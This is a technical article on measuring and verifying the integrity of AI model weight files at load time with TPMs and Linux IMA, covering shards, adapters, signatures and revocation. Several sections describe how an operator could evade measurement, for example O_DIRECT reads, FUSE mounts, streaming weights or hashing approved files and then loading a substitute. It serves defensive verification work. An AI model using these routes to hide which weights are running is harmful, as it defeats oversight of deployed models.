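# Load-time integrity measurement of AI model weight files

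## Weights files, hashes and the record of a machine's state

Load-time integrity measurement means computing a short fingerprint of each file in an AI model as a server loads it, and recording the fingerprint so that nobody can later change the record undetected. The technique comes from computer security, where administrators use it to check operating systems and programs. It matters for AI because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training produced. Two servers running identical programs can give different answers if they load different weights, and a remote user who sees the answers cannot see which weights were loaded.

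### What a weights file holds

A weights file contains some or all of a model's trained parameters. Many openly published models use safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public site for sharing models. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of such a file give the length of a header. The header is text that lists every tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's matrix) with its name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format allows no gaps between tensors, which stops anyone from hiding a second file in unused space.

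The safetensors format does not constrain parameter values. If someone slightly changes every parameter, the file is still valid, so loading it successfully does not show that it is the right file. The older pickle format is worse because loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. An attacker could use a tampered pickle file to take over the server as well as change the model.

Current files are very large. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 149 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and 805 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI in July 2026, takes up 1.56 TB (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). All three models take up slightly more than half a byte per parameter because developers now publish weights at low numerical precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, for example, lists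 a four-bit format for the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

Developers split files of this size into shards. The saving function in Hugging Face's Transformers library does so automatically above 50 GB, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, and it also writes an index file that maps each parameter's name to the shard holding it. One copy of the Kimi K3 repository on Hugging Face has 118 files, including 96 shards, most of them about 17 GB. The index is easy to overlook, but it determines which shard each parameter is loaded from. Suppose an attacker adds a 97th shard containing one altered layer and edits the index to point there. The 96 original shards would still pass any check, but a loader that follows the index would load the altered layer.

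### From the disk to the accelerator

*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) analyses the start-up of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. vLLM reads the model's configuration, loads the tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbers), and builds an empty model structure in memory. It then loads the weights, which by default it memory-maps from safetensors files.

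Memory mapping is a way for a program to have the operating system present a file as part of the program's own memory. Opening a mapped file moves almost no data. *DeepServe* (2025) explains that the system reads from storage only when the program touches a part of the file that is not yet in memory. Linux puts the data it reads into the page cache, an area of main memory that holds recent file contents. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*, normal reads, writes and mappings go through this cache, although a program can bypass it with the O_DIRECT option.

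File contents stay in the cache after the program that read them exits. Kabakibo and colleagues ran most of their tests with the files already cached, so the weights effectively came from main memory. When memory runs short, Linux discards cached file contents and reads them from the disk again the next time a program needs them. A program can therefore receive one file through two separate disk reads, some time apart.

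The bytes go from the cache to the accelerator, usually a GPU, which has its own memory. *InstantInfer* (2026) describes the traditional method as moving one tensor at a time from disk to host memory and then to GPU memory. The transfer may start from the mapped pages or pass through a staging buffer in the program's memory, as *UMLoad* (2026) describes. A staging buffer is one more copy that someone could alter.

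The contents of GPU memory are generally not a byte-for-byte copy of the weight files. When Zhu and colleagues spread DeepSeek-V4-Pro over four GPUs, each held 217 GB, or 868 GB in all, compared with 805 GB on disk. Some of the extra data came from weights that every GPU needs its own copy of, and some from rearranging the numbers into the layout the chip computes with. A verifier therefore can't simply hash the GPU's memory and compare the result with the hash of a file.

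Several arrangements depart from this path, and each moves the point at which a check would have to happen:

- Some loaders skip the copy in host memory. Kabakibo and colleagues tested one, CoreWeave's Tensorizer, that places tensors directly in the GPU.
- On machines where processor and accelerator share memory, the mapped file can itself serve as the accelerator's storage, as in the design of *The Ingestion Tax* (2026). If Linux then evicts part of the file, the model's own computation triggers a fresh read from disk.
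- When a model does not fit in memory, the Transformers library can write the remaining weights to an offload folder and read them back on every pass through the model. Those are new files, and the model's publisher never hashed them.
- A server can copy weights straight from another server's GPUs. Zhu and colleagues filled each new copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about a third of a second this way. The receiving machine never opens a weights file, so file measurement on that machine has nothing to record.

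### What "the approved model" includes

Weights do nothing without several small files that control how the model runs. A configuration file (7 kB for Kimi K3) defines the architecture and usually the number type in which the library loads the weights. Swapping entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary changes which words reach the model. The chat template combines a user's messages and any standing instructions into the single text the model reads, so an extra line there could add an instruction to every request. In a copy of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 on Hugging Face, the template is a separate file of 112 lines.

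Some models also ship their own code. The *Kimi K2.7 Code* repository from Moonshot AI includes two Python files that define the model, alongside a 23.6 MB shard index. Hugging Face recommends loading a specific revision of such models, identified by its commit hash, so that the code cannot change between loads.

Integrity checks are most likely to miss adapters. An adapter is a comparatively small file of additional parameters that changes a base model's behaviour without changing its files, so every shard of the base model can still match its approved hash after an operator loads one. For this reason, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them.

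Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* page offers a third party's compressed conversion of K3, which takes 864.81 GiB against the original's 1,453.8 GiB. Users may well call both versions Kimi K3, but they have no weights files in common, so somebody has to approve the converted files separately. The conversion also embeds the chat template in the model file, so a hash of that file covers the template, whereas hashes of the original safetensors weights files do not.

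Approving a model means choosing an exact set of files, including the index, adapters and code, and recording the hash of each one.

### Hashes, signatures and the vocabulary of checking

A cryptographic hash function takes input of any length and produces a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a 53-byte settings file or a 17 GB shard. The same input always gives the same output, changing one bit gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who holds the right hash can therefore recognise the right file, wherever it came from. Computing the hash requires reading every byte, which Spoczynski and Melara say takes several minutes for a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor.

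A hash identifies a file, and a digital signature also shows who approved it. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Signatures let a publisher approve a new version without sending a new list of hashes to every server. Unlike a hash check, however, a signature check alone will accept an outdated model, because last year's signed version still carries a valid signature.

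Measurement means computing a file's hash and recording it, without judging whether the file is acceptable. Appraisal means comparing the hash or signature with an approved one and refusing access if they do not match. An approved hash is called a reference value. A server that hashes shard 12 and logs the result has measured the shard. If it then refuses to open the shard because the hash is wrong, it has also appraised it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) does both when programs open or execute files.

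Appraisal protects the machine's owner from bad files, while measurement produces a record that the owner can show to somebody else. That record is of little use unless the other person has reason to believe it. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, appraisal is local and needs neither special hardware nor an outside checker, but measurement requires both.

### A register that only moves forward

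Those grounds come from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip, or a virtual equivalent, that keeps hashes in protected registers and signs them on request. Its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs) have an odd property: software cannot write a chosen value into them. It can only extend them, and the TPM then computes

```
new PCR = H(old PCR || new hash)
```

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end.

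Suppose a register starts at zero, and a server loads an adapter with hash A and then a weights file with hash B. After the adapter, the register holds P1 = H(0 || A). After the weights file, it holds P2 = H(P1 || B) = H(H(0 || A) || B). Loading the files in the opposite order would give H(H(0 || B) || A), which is a different value. The final value depends on every entry and on their order.

Suppose that nobody approved the adapter, and an administrator wants to erase the evidence. The register would have to hold H(0 || B), the value it would have had without the adapter. Extending is the only operation available, so the administrator needs some value X for which H(P2 || X) equals H(0 || B). This requires finding two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with SHA-256. Restarting the machine resets these registers to their starting values, but it also unloads everything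 and restarts the record. A soft reboot, in which Linux starts a new kernel without resetting the hardware, leaves the PCRs unchanged, according to the IMA documentation.

Nobody can tell from a single number what was measured, so the kernel also keeps an event log, an ordered list of what it measured, with names and hashes. The log sits unprotected in ordinary memory, but anyone can detect tampering by running the extend rule over the entries and comparing the result with the register. The TPM will sign the register's value in a statement called a quote.

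The TPM receives only a short hash from software, not the files themselves. If the software sends a false hash, the TPM extends the register with it just as it would with a true one.

### Measured boot and secure boot

So the record is only as reliable as the software that feeds it, and measured boot is the usual way to establish what that software is. *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues) describes the sequence. Each component in the start-up chain (firmware, then bootloader, then operating system kernel) hashes the next one, appends the hash to the event log and extends a PCR with it before handing over control. A tampered kernel cannot hide the change, because its hash is in the PCR before its first instruction runs. Nothing measures the start of the chain, typically code fixed in the hardware, so it has to be trusted. IMA continues the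 chain in the running system. The first entry in its own log is a hash over PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the files it measures later to the way the machine started.

Secure boot checks a signature at each step of the same chain, and the machine does not start if a signature is invalid. This is a form of appraisal, whereas measured boot only takes measurements. A machine with only measured boot will start a tampered kernel and leave evidence of it. Secure boot alone prevents the kernel from starting but gives an outsider no record to inspect. A machine can use both at once.

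### Four adversaries

How much any of this is worth depends on whom it has to stop.

The weakest attacker can alter a stored file before it is loaded but controls nothing afterwards. This could be an intruder in a model repository or someone with write access to the shared disk from which servers load. Comparing hashes with reference values detects the change, provided the reference values were obtained through a separate channel and cover the small files as well as the shards.

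An administrator with root access, which gives full control of the running operating system, is much harder to defend against. This administrator can replace files, restart the serving program with other settings, and often change memory directly. The IMA documentation puts memory attacks outside IMA's scope, such as altering a memory-mapped file after the first access. Serving software commonly loads weights by memory-mapping them. The extend rule still prevents this administrator from deleting what the machine has already recorded, but it does not help with actions that produce no record.

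A storage device, or the host underneath a virtual machine, can also return false data. Bohling and colleagues built such a device by modifying a virtual disk to supply the genuine file on the first read and an altered one on later reads, so Linux hashed the genuine bytes but ran the altered ones. The attack requires the file to drop out of the page cache between the two reads, which could realistically happen with a model of a terabyte or more on an ordinary server. A host can also tamper with a virtual machine's memory. Confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent this by having the processor shield their memory from the host.

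The last adversary is the operator who deliberately serves a different model from the advertised one, perhaps a cheaper one. The operator owns the machines, picks the reference values and holds the signing keys, so they can approve the substitute, and appraisal offers no protection. They can also keep one server running the advertised model for inspection while sending customers' requests to another. A measurement helps against this adversary only if an outsider can check it against reference values of their own choosing and confirm that it came from the machine that answered the request.

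## How Linux measures a file when it is opened

IMA began as a way to check programs. Reiner Sailer and colleagues at IBM published the design in 2004, and Linux has included it since version 2.6.30, released in 2009. The policy reference in the Linux kernel (2008) documentation still describes IMA as keeping a list of hashes of "executables and other sensitive system files". A 17 GB shard is neither, but the same code can hash it if an administrator has written a rule covering it and the loader opens it in the ordinary way.

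### From the open call to the log

Most of the work happens in a kernel function named process_measurement, in *ima_main.c* (2008), by Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues, a source file that kernel developers have kept revising. Suppose a serving program opens shard 12 of a model. Linux makes its usual permission checks and then runs a hook, a point at which security code runs before the kernel completes an operation. IMA's hook for opened files has the name FILE_CHECK. It calls process_measurement, which goes through these steps:

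1. It returns at once if the machine has no IMA policy, or if the thing being opened is not a regular file. Pipes, network connections and raw disk devices are not regular files.
2. It compares the open with the policy, an ordered list of rules about which account is opening what, and how. If no rule asks for a measurement, no hashing takes place.
3. It looks up IMA's own record for the file, which the kernel holds in memory for each inode (the kernel's object for a file, whatever its name). If the record shows that the file's hash has already gone into the right PCR, there is nothing more to do.
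4. Otherwise it reads the file from beginning to end and hashes it.
5. It builds a log entry, hashes the entry, appends the entry to the event log and extends PCR 10 with the entry's hash.
6. It returns, and the open succeeds.

The serving program gets its file handle only after step 6. If a measurement rule applies, the kernel reads all 17 GB before the open completes, even if the program needs only the header, so memory mapping no longer gives a quick start.

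IMA locks a file while measuring it. If eight worker processes, one per GPU, open shard 12 together, one of them triggers the hash. The other seven wait, and IMA then reuses the recorded result for them.

A policy that only measures never blocks an open. Even if hashing fails in step 4, the function returns success and the program gets the file. Blocking an open requires appraisal, which needs its own rules.

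### Reading a log line

Administrators can read the event log as text from a virtual file, ascii_runtime_measurements, under /sys/kernel/security. A line for shard 12 would look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
10 4b1e…a7 ima-ng sha256:9f2c…31 /srv/models/k3/model-00012-of-00096.safetensors
```

- `10` is the PCR that the kernel extended. A rule can name a different one.
- `4b1e…a7` is the hash of the log entry itself, which also goes to the TPM.
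- `ima-ng` is the template, meaning the layout of the fields that follow.
- `sha256:9f2c…31` is the hash of the file's contents, with the algorithm's name. This is the value to compare with a reference value.
- The last field is the file's path.

The TPM therefore never receives the shard's own hash. It receives a hash over the fields, which Zohar and Hall (2008) compute in *ima_crypto.c* as

```
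entry hash = H(len(d) || d || len(p) || p)
```

where d is the file-hash field, p is the path, and each length takes up four bytes. PCR 10 thus commits to the name as well as the contents. That is useful for a sharded model, because the index file refers to shards by name, and a verifier can check that the right hash appears under the right one.

A TPM can hold several banks of PCRs, one for each hash algorithm, and the kernel computes a separate entry hash for each bank. The text log contains only one hash per entry, which is a 40-digit SHA-1 hash in the sample lines in Linux kernel commit messages. A verifier checking the SHA-256 bank therefore has to recompute the entry hashes from the fields in the log.

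The kernel's build configuration sets the default algorithm for hashing files, and the boot option `ima_hash` overrides it, according to the IMA documentation. If a file already carries a stored hash or signature, the kernel uses the algorithm given there instead. A verifier cannot compare a publisher's SHA-256 hashes with SHA-512 hashes in the log.

Among the other templates, `ima-sig` adds the file's signature, so a verifier can check who approved a shard without knowing its hash in advance. `ima-buf` records raw data instead of a file's hash. For example, the kernel uses it to log its own version string. `ima-ngv2` records whether the hash is an ordinary file hash or an fs-verity digest.

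The line does not show when the file was opened, or which account and program opened it. IMA has a separate audit feature that records all three, but it writes them to the ordinary system audit log, which PCR 10 does not protect.

Each record in the log takes up to 300 bytes, according to *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation, so the 118 files of the Kimi K3 copy described earlier would add at most about 35 kB. The log gets large when rules cover files that change often. A pull request for Linux 7.2 (2026) by Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, lets administrators remove old records from kernel memory. Zohar warns in it that this breaks remote attestation unless somebody saves the records and can produce them on request.

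### One line per file

IMA measures an unchanged file only once, as long as its record of the file stays in memory. After logging shard 12, the kernel marks the shard's in-memory record, and later opens by any process add almost no overhead. A reboot or a detected change to the file clears the record. Linux can also drop the inode from memory when nothing is using the file, which removes IMA's record too. IMA then hashes all 17 GB again at the next open.

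That second hash usually adds nothing to the log, because the kernel keeps a table of the entries it has logged and skips any new entry that matches an old one. Zohar (2008) notes in *ima_api.c* that a match can occur when the kernel has flushed the inode since the first measurement.

The log lists each distinct file once, however many times it is loaded. If a server loads an approved model, then a substitute, then the approved model again, the log shows only the approved model's files followed by the substitute's. A verifier can tell that the substitute was on the machine at some point since boot, but not which model is answering requests now. A cautious verifier would therefore reject any machine whose log contains an unapproved weights file, whatever came after it.

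The kernel build option CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE disables the hash table, which allows repeated entries in the log. Its effect is limited because the kernel still skips the whole measurement procedure while its in-memory record marks the file as already measured.

Linux can also measure a weight file when a program opens it without loading the model. If an administrator runs a checksum tool over the model directory from an account that the policy covers, the log gains the same lines as if vLLM had loaded the model.

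### Why the built-in rules miss weights

IMA has hooks for several events. BPRM_CHECK runs when someone executes a program, MMAP_CHECK when a program maps a file into memory, MODULE_CHECK when the kernel loads a module, and FILE_CHECK when a program opens a file.

Serving software commonly memory-maps weight files, but the MMAP_CHECK hook does not measure them. It calls process_measurement only when a program asks for executable memory, as it does for a shared library, and loaders map weights for reading. A policy with only an MMAP_CHECK rule will therefore log the serving program's libraries and none of its weight shards. A program has to open a file before mapping it, however, so FILE_CHECK does run, and the shards are measured if a FILE_CHECK rule matches them.

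Linux measures no files by default, because it loads no measurement rules unless someone selects a built-in policy at boot (Zohar 2008, *ima_policy.c*). The usual choice is "tcb", short for trusted computing base, the set of components that everything else on the machine relies on. Under this policy, Linux measures executed programs, executable mappings, kernel modules, firmware, and files that root opens for reading.

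Good practice is to run a server under an ordinary service account with no special privileges. The root condition in "tcb" then excludes the weights, because files opened by such an account match none of its rules. Files opened by a server running as root in a container usually do match, because the container's root is the machine's real root account unless the administrator has mapped it to another. Two servers with the same model and the same IMA policy can therefore produce different logs, one with every shard in it and one with none.

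The "tcb" policy also skips file opens on tmpfs, a file system that exists only in memory. Users often copy weights there to speed up repeated loading, but the log then omits those copies, even when root reads them.

The IMA documentation advises against measuring every file that anybody reads. The TPM is slow, and frequently changing files fill the log with hashes that have no reference values. A comment in Zohar's code warns that even the "tcb" rules are dangerous, because ordinary users can exhaust the machine's memory just by building and running programs.

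### Writing a rule for weights

A rule consists of an action and some conditions. The simplest way to select weights is to keep them on a file system of their own and refer to it by its unique identifier:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=3f6c1a52-90de-4b7e-a1c4-5d2e8b07f913
```

`func` names the hook. `mask` gives the kind of access, and the caret makes the rule match any open that includes reading, such as one for both reading and writing. Without the caret, the rule matches only read-only opens. `fsuuid` restricts the rule to one file system. The rule has no condition on the account, so it applies to both root and service accounts.

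Putting the whole model directory there covers the index, the adapters and the other small files too.

The alternative is to select files by security label. SELinux, a Linux access-control system, attaches a label with a type to every file, and a rule can match on that type:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ obj_type=model_weights_t
```

The type `model_weights_t` is a made-up name that the machine's SELinux policy would have to define. Labels apply to individual files rather than whole disks, which suits a machine that stores weights alongside other data. However, the SELinux and IMA policies must then be kept consistent. If the label doesn't exist when the machine loads its IMA policy at boot, the kernel rejects the rule and, according to the IMA documentation, the machine will not start.

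If an administrator reloads the SELinux policy on a running machine and the new version lacks the type named in a rule, Zohar's code prints a warning and keeps the rule, but the rule no longer matches any file. The machine keeps working, but the next model it loads is not recorded in the log.

The kernel applies the first `measure` or `dont_measure` rule that matches a file, so an administrator who wants to measure weights on tmpfs has to place the rule for them above the line that excludes tmpfs.

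A custom policy replaces the built-in one. If it consists only of the weights rule, the kernel stops measuring programs and libraries, and a verifier learns which weights a server opened but nothing about the software that opened them. A usable policy needs both:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=3f6c1a52-90de-4b7e-a1c4-5d2e8b07f913
measure func=MODULE_CHECK
measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
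measure func=POLICY_CHECK
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK
```

This still leaves a gap, which is large for AI servers because much serving software, including vLLM, is mostly Python. When Python imports a module, it opens and reads the file without triggering the program hook or the mapping hook. The log would therefore contain the hash of the Python interpreter but not of the code it ran. A second FILE_CHECK rule for the file system that holds the Python environment fixes this.

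The kernel never deletes rules from a custom policy, so an administrator cannot remove one while the machine is running. If the machine loaded a custom policy at boot, later updates only add rules at the end, so a new `dont_measure` rule cannot override an earlier match. If there was no custom policy at boot, the first one loaded on the running machine replaces the built-in rules. An administrator can also reboot with a different policy.

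An outsider therefore needs to know which rules were in force, because a log made without rules for weight files looks as clean as an empty one. POLICY_CHECK measures the policy when the kernel reads it from a file, but not when someone writes the rules line by line into the kernel's interface. A 2026 Linux kernel commit by Enrico Bravi covers that case by recording the policy's text in the log when the policy takes effect.

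The rules above also depend on a file's location or label. An operator who wants to load a different model without a log entry can put it on another disk or leave off the label. A rule can instead match the account that reads the file, with a condition such as `uid=990` for the server's account. It then matches files from anywhere, including every temporary and cache file the server reads. An operator can still avoid this rule by having a process under another account open the file and pass the open handle to the server, which then maps the file without opening it.

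### How long the hash takes

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so several processor cores cannot share the work of hashing one file. The kernel reads the file one memory page at a time, usually 4,096 bytes, and adds each page to the hash. A 17 GB shard has about four million pages.

If the "several minutes" that Spoczynski and Melara give for a 100 GB model means five, the speed is about 0.33 GB per second. Processors with dedicated SHA-256 instructions are faster, and it is reasonable to assume 1 to 2 GB per second for one core. The times below are size divided by speed.

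| Speed of one core | 17 GB shard | 140 GB model | 1 TB model | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s | 51 s | 7 min | 50 min | 78 min |
| 1 GB/s | 17 s | 2 min 20 s | 16 min 40 s | 26 min |
| 2 GB/s | 8.5 s | 1 min 10 s | 8 min 20 s | 13 min |

IMA can hash the shards of a model in parallel because its lock covers only one file. A loader that opens eight shards from eight threads gets eight hashes at once. At 1 GB per second each, a 1 TB model would take about two minutes, if the storage can deliver 8 GB per second. A loader that opens shards one after another gets no such benefit. IMA could once also hand large files to separate hashing hardware, but a Linux kernel merge in April 2026 removed that option.

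Some of this time would be spent anyway, because the server has to read the weights from disk to load them. The kernel reads through the page cache, so after hashing, the contents are already in main memory and the server doesn't have to fetch them again. But if the machine has less free memory than the model needs, Linux evicts the early shards while hashing the later ones, and the server has to reread them from disk. This second read delays loading and lets a malicious disk, like the one Bohling and colleagues built, return different data from what the kernel hashed.

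Ten minutes of hashing matters little for a server that starts once a month, but it matters more to operators who start copies of a model in response to demand. Hashing DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 2 GB per second takes nearly seven minutes, while the GPU-to-GPU copy that Zhu and colleagues made took a fraction of a second. Most of the loading methods with the strongest commercial case leave IMA with little or nothing to hash.

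### Direct I/O

Some fast loaders open files with the O_DIRECT option, because bypassing the page cache saves a copy.

IMA does not hash files opened with the O_DIRECT option. Zohar and Hall's hashing function checks for the option and returns an error before reading the file. The kernel still writes a log entry with the correct path and an all-zero file hash, extends PCR 10 with that entry, and lets the open succeed. It does not mark the file as measured, so a later open without O_DIRECT produces a real hash.

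In the commit *ima: audit log files opened with O_DIRECT flag*, Zohar presented this check as a stopgap until someone solved a remaining problem with recalculating hashes when a file closes. The check is still in the 2026 source. Under an appraisal rule, unlike a measurement rule, the kernel refuses direct opens unless the rule includes `permit_directio`.

A verifier can reject a line of zeros in the log. But if a process under the policy has already opened the shard normally, IMA has already marked it as measured, and a later direct open adds no line. An operator could adopt this as a workaround in good faith, reading every shard once with an ordinary tool to get real hashes into the log and then starting the fast loader. The log would be complete and correct, but every byte the model runs on would come from a second, unmeasured read of the disk. Linux also lets a program switch a file it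 has already opened to direct I/O, which has the same effect without a separate tool.

### FUSE and network file systems

Many operators keep weights in object storage, a service that holds data as named objects and delivers them over web requests. They can mount this storage as a directory through FUSE, a Linux facility that lets an ordinary program act as a file system. The serving software then opens what look like local files, and FILE_CHECK runs as usual.

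The kernel cannot detect changes to a FUSE file, so for FUSE mounts that an administrator set up, process_measurement discards its earlier result and hashes the file again on every open. If eight worker processes each open every shard of a 1 TB model, the kernel hashes 8 TB. Opening a shard also fetches all of it over the network, even with tools designed to fetch only the parts a program needs. Under a measurement-only policy, the kernel does not rehash files on mounts that an ordinary user set up, although those mounts are less trustworthy.

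The hash is less reliable for files on FUSE file systems, which the IMA documentation calls "inherently untrusted", because the program behind the mount can return one set of bytes when the kernel hashes the file and another when the server reads it. In October 2025, Jann Horn added an `fs_subtype` condition to the IMA policy language, which lets an administrator choose which kinds of FUSE mount to measure. Horn notes in the commit message that the FUSE program supplies the subtype itself, so the condition is reliable only where the administrator controls who can mount file systems.

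The kernel function process_measurement has no special case for network file systems such as NFS, where a shared server holds the files. A shard on NFS is a regular file, so the first open reads it over the network and hashes it. After that, IMA checks for new contents only when a process on the same machine closes a file it had open for writing, so it doesn't notice if someone replaces the shard from another machine. Going by the source code, the kernel then keeps using the earlier result for as long as it keeps its record of the file, and later opens of the altered shard go unmeasured. This matters when many servers load weights from one shared disk.

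### Loads with no file to measure

Weights can also reach a server without any open that IMA could usefully measure:

- A loader can stream shards from object storage over the network straight into its own memory or the GPU's. It reads from a network connection, which is not a regular file, so process_measurement does nothing. Copying from another server's GPUs has the same result.
- A program can read weights from a raw disk device, or receive them through a pipe from another process.
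- A program can create a file, download a shard into it and read the shard back through the same handle. The only open took place when the file was empty. If a rule matched, the log holds the hash of an empty file, which in SHA-256 begins e3b0c442.

In all these cases the event log remains valid and agrees with PCR 10. A verifier can require a log entry for every approved shard, which detects a server that only streams its weights. An operator can evade this check by running a checksum tool over the approved files, which produces every expected entry, and then streaming a different model.

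To rule that out, the verifier has to know that the serving program takes its weights only from the measured files. IMA can help by logging the hashes of the program, its libraries and its Python code, but it doesn't hash the arguments passed to the program. If the program accepts the location of its model as an argument, it can load weights from the approved directory or from a network address, and the program's log entries will be identical in both cases.

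## How Linux refuses a file that is not approved

When a program opens a file covered by an appraisal rule, the kernel looks for an approved value stored alongside the file and checks the file against it before allowing access.

### The security.ima attribute

Many Linux file systems can store extended attributes, small pieces of named data kept apart from a file's contents. IMA uses one called `security.ima`. Running `getfattr -m - -e hex -d` on shard 12 might print this, with an invented and shortened hash:

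```
security.ima=0x04049f2c…31
```

The first byte, 04, marks the value as a hash. The next byte gives the algorithm (04 again, for SHA-256), and the remaining 32 bytes are the hash. According to the IMA documentation, a value that begins with 03 is a signature, which also contains an identifier for the public key the kernel should use to check it.

A web download does not include extended attributes, so someone on the receiving side has to add the attribute to a shard from Hugging Face. If the file system does not support extended attributes, the kernel has nothing to compare the file against, so an appraisal rule blocks every file.

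### What the kernel checks during an open

Suppose a server opens shard 12 under a rule that requires a signature. The kernel function `process_measurement` first reads the file's `security.ima` attribute, which determines the hash algorithm. The kernel then hashes all 17 GB, and if a measurement rule also matches, it uses the same hash for both rules. It then looks up the hash in a list of revoked files, checks the file's metadata if that feature is on, and verifies the signature. If any of these steps fails, the program gets a "Permission denied" error.

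The kernel hashes a shard before checking its signature, so it reads even an unsigned shard in full before refusing it. It also writes its log entry before it appraises the file, so the event log includes refused shards as well as accepted ones. A verifier who rejects every machine with an unapproved weights file in its log will therefore reject some machines whose kernel blocked that file.

"Permission denied" is also the error for an ordinary lack of access rights. The audit log gives the actual cause, in wording that comes from Zohar's *ima appraise* (2011), the kernel's appraisal code:

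| Cause in the audit log | Usual meaning for a weights file |
|---|---|
| missing-hash | Somebody copied the file in without an attribute |
| invalid-hash | The contents differ from the stored hash |
| IMA-signature-required | The rule requires a signature, and the file has only a hash or nothing |
| invalid-signature | The contents changed after signing |
| missing-HMAC | Metadata checking is on, but nobody has protected this file's metadata |
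| invalid-HMAC | Somebody changed the owner, permissions, label or stored hash |

The kernel blocks files only in enforce mode, which is the default. In log mode it records failures but still lets the file open. In fix mode, if a file's stored hash is missing or wrong, the kernel writes a new one computed from the file's current contents.

The built-in appraisal rules are a poor fit for weights. According to the IMA documentation, they cover files that root owns, whoever opens them, and they exempt tmpfs. A model directory that belongs to a service account falls outside them. A rule for a separate weights disk looks like this:

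```
appraise func=FILE_CHECK fsuuid=3f6c1a52-90de-4b7e-a1c4-5d2e8b07f913 appraise_type=imasig
```

`appraise_type=imasig` makes a signature compulsory. The rule has no `mask` condition, so it also applies when a program opens a file for writing.

### A stored hash or a signature

The IMA documentation describes an easy way to create the stored hashes. An administrator boots in fix mode, reads every file once so that the kernel stores a hash for each, and reboots in enforce mode. The kernel then approves each file as it was when hashed, including any shard that somebody had already altered.

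If a process with write permission edits an adapter under a rule that covers writing, the kernel replaces the stored hash with a hash of the new contents when the last writer closes the file. That suits a settings file, but it doesn't protect a shard that should never change. The kernel also hashes newly created files under such a rule, so a fresh download receives a hash of whatever arrived. A rule that matches only reading leaves the old hash in place, and the kernel then refuses the edited file. A process with the administrative privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which root normally has, can still write a matching hash itself.

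The kernel cannot renew a signature, because the private key should be on another machine. If the rule covers writing, the kernel refuses to open a signed file for writing, even for root. The file can still be deleted and replaced, because neither step opens the old file.

A downloader can create a model shard and write to it, but once it closes the file, no process can open the shard again until someone attaches a signature. An interrupted 17 GB download therefore cannot resume in place. It is simpler to download to another disk, sign the files there, and copy them across with their attributes.

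Without `appraise_type=imasig`, a rule accepts either a hash or a signature. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can then replace the signature with an ordinary hash, and the file becomes editable again.

A kernel bug could also remove signatures by accident until Coiby Xu fixed it in an October 2025 commit. When IMA and metadata protection were both in fix mode, the kernel overwrote a file's signature with a hash if a program attached the signature and then set the file's SELinux label before closing it. An administrator who signs shards and then labels them could easily have lost signatures this way on an older kernel.

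### Which keys the kernel accepts

The kernel accepts a signature only if the matching public key is on its `.ima` keyring, a protected list of keys in kernel memory. Even root can add a key only if a key the kernel already trusts has signed its certificate. The trusted keys are those compiled into the kernel, further keys that a trusted key has signed, and, on kernels built to allow it, Machine Owner Keys. The machine's owner registers a Machine Owner Key with the `mokutil` tool and confirms it in a firmware menu at the next boot. Operators running a distributor's standard kernel will usually have to register their own key this way before the kernel accepts weights signed with it.

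An appraisal rule cannot specify which key must have signed a file. The policy language has a `keyrings` condition, but it works only in rules that measure the loading of keys. Any key on `.ima` can therefore approve any file. A key added so that a machine learning team can sign shards can also approve programs. If the distributor's key is on the keyring, any file the distributor has signed passes appraisal as a weights file, though most of these files would fail to load.

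The signature format changed in 2026. Version 2 signs the file's hash directly. Version 3 signs a small structure containing the hash, the algorithm and the kind of hash, so nobody can pass off a signature over an fs-verity digest as one over an ordinary file hash. According to Zohar, version 3 has also worked for regular files since Linux 7.1, and Linux 7.2 added ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, for version 3 only. A rule with `appraise_type=sigv3` requires version 3, whereas `imasig` accepts both. Neither version includes a file name, a model version or a date.

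### Revoking a file

A 2019 Linux kernel commit lets administrators block a single file by adding its hash to the `.blacklist` keyring. Nayna Jain justified the change by noting that revoking a key disables everything it ever signed. At first the kernel checked the keyring only for files with the signature appended to their contents, such as kernel modules. A 2023 commit by Eric Snowberg extended the check to other appraised files, but going by Zohar's code, the kernel still skips it for ordinary files whose rule does not require a signature.

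Withdrawing a release of Kimi K3 means blacklisting the hashes of its 96 shards and its small files. Salaün (2021), in *certs*, let root add hashes to the blacklist keyring of a running machine, but only if they are signed by a key on the built-in trusted keyring. On a distributor's kernel those keys normally belong to the distributor, so the operator of a model server cannot sign the hashes. The only other routes are to build a kernel with the hashes compiled in, or to get them into dbx, the firmware's list of forbidden hashes, which the kernel also loads into the blacklist keyring. Nobody can remove a hash from that keyring while the system is running.

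Revocation may also fail to block a file that the kernel has already appraised. If the file has not changed, the kernel reuses its stored result on later opens without checking the revocation list again. A server that has already mapped the shard also keeps using it.

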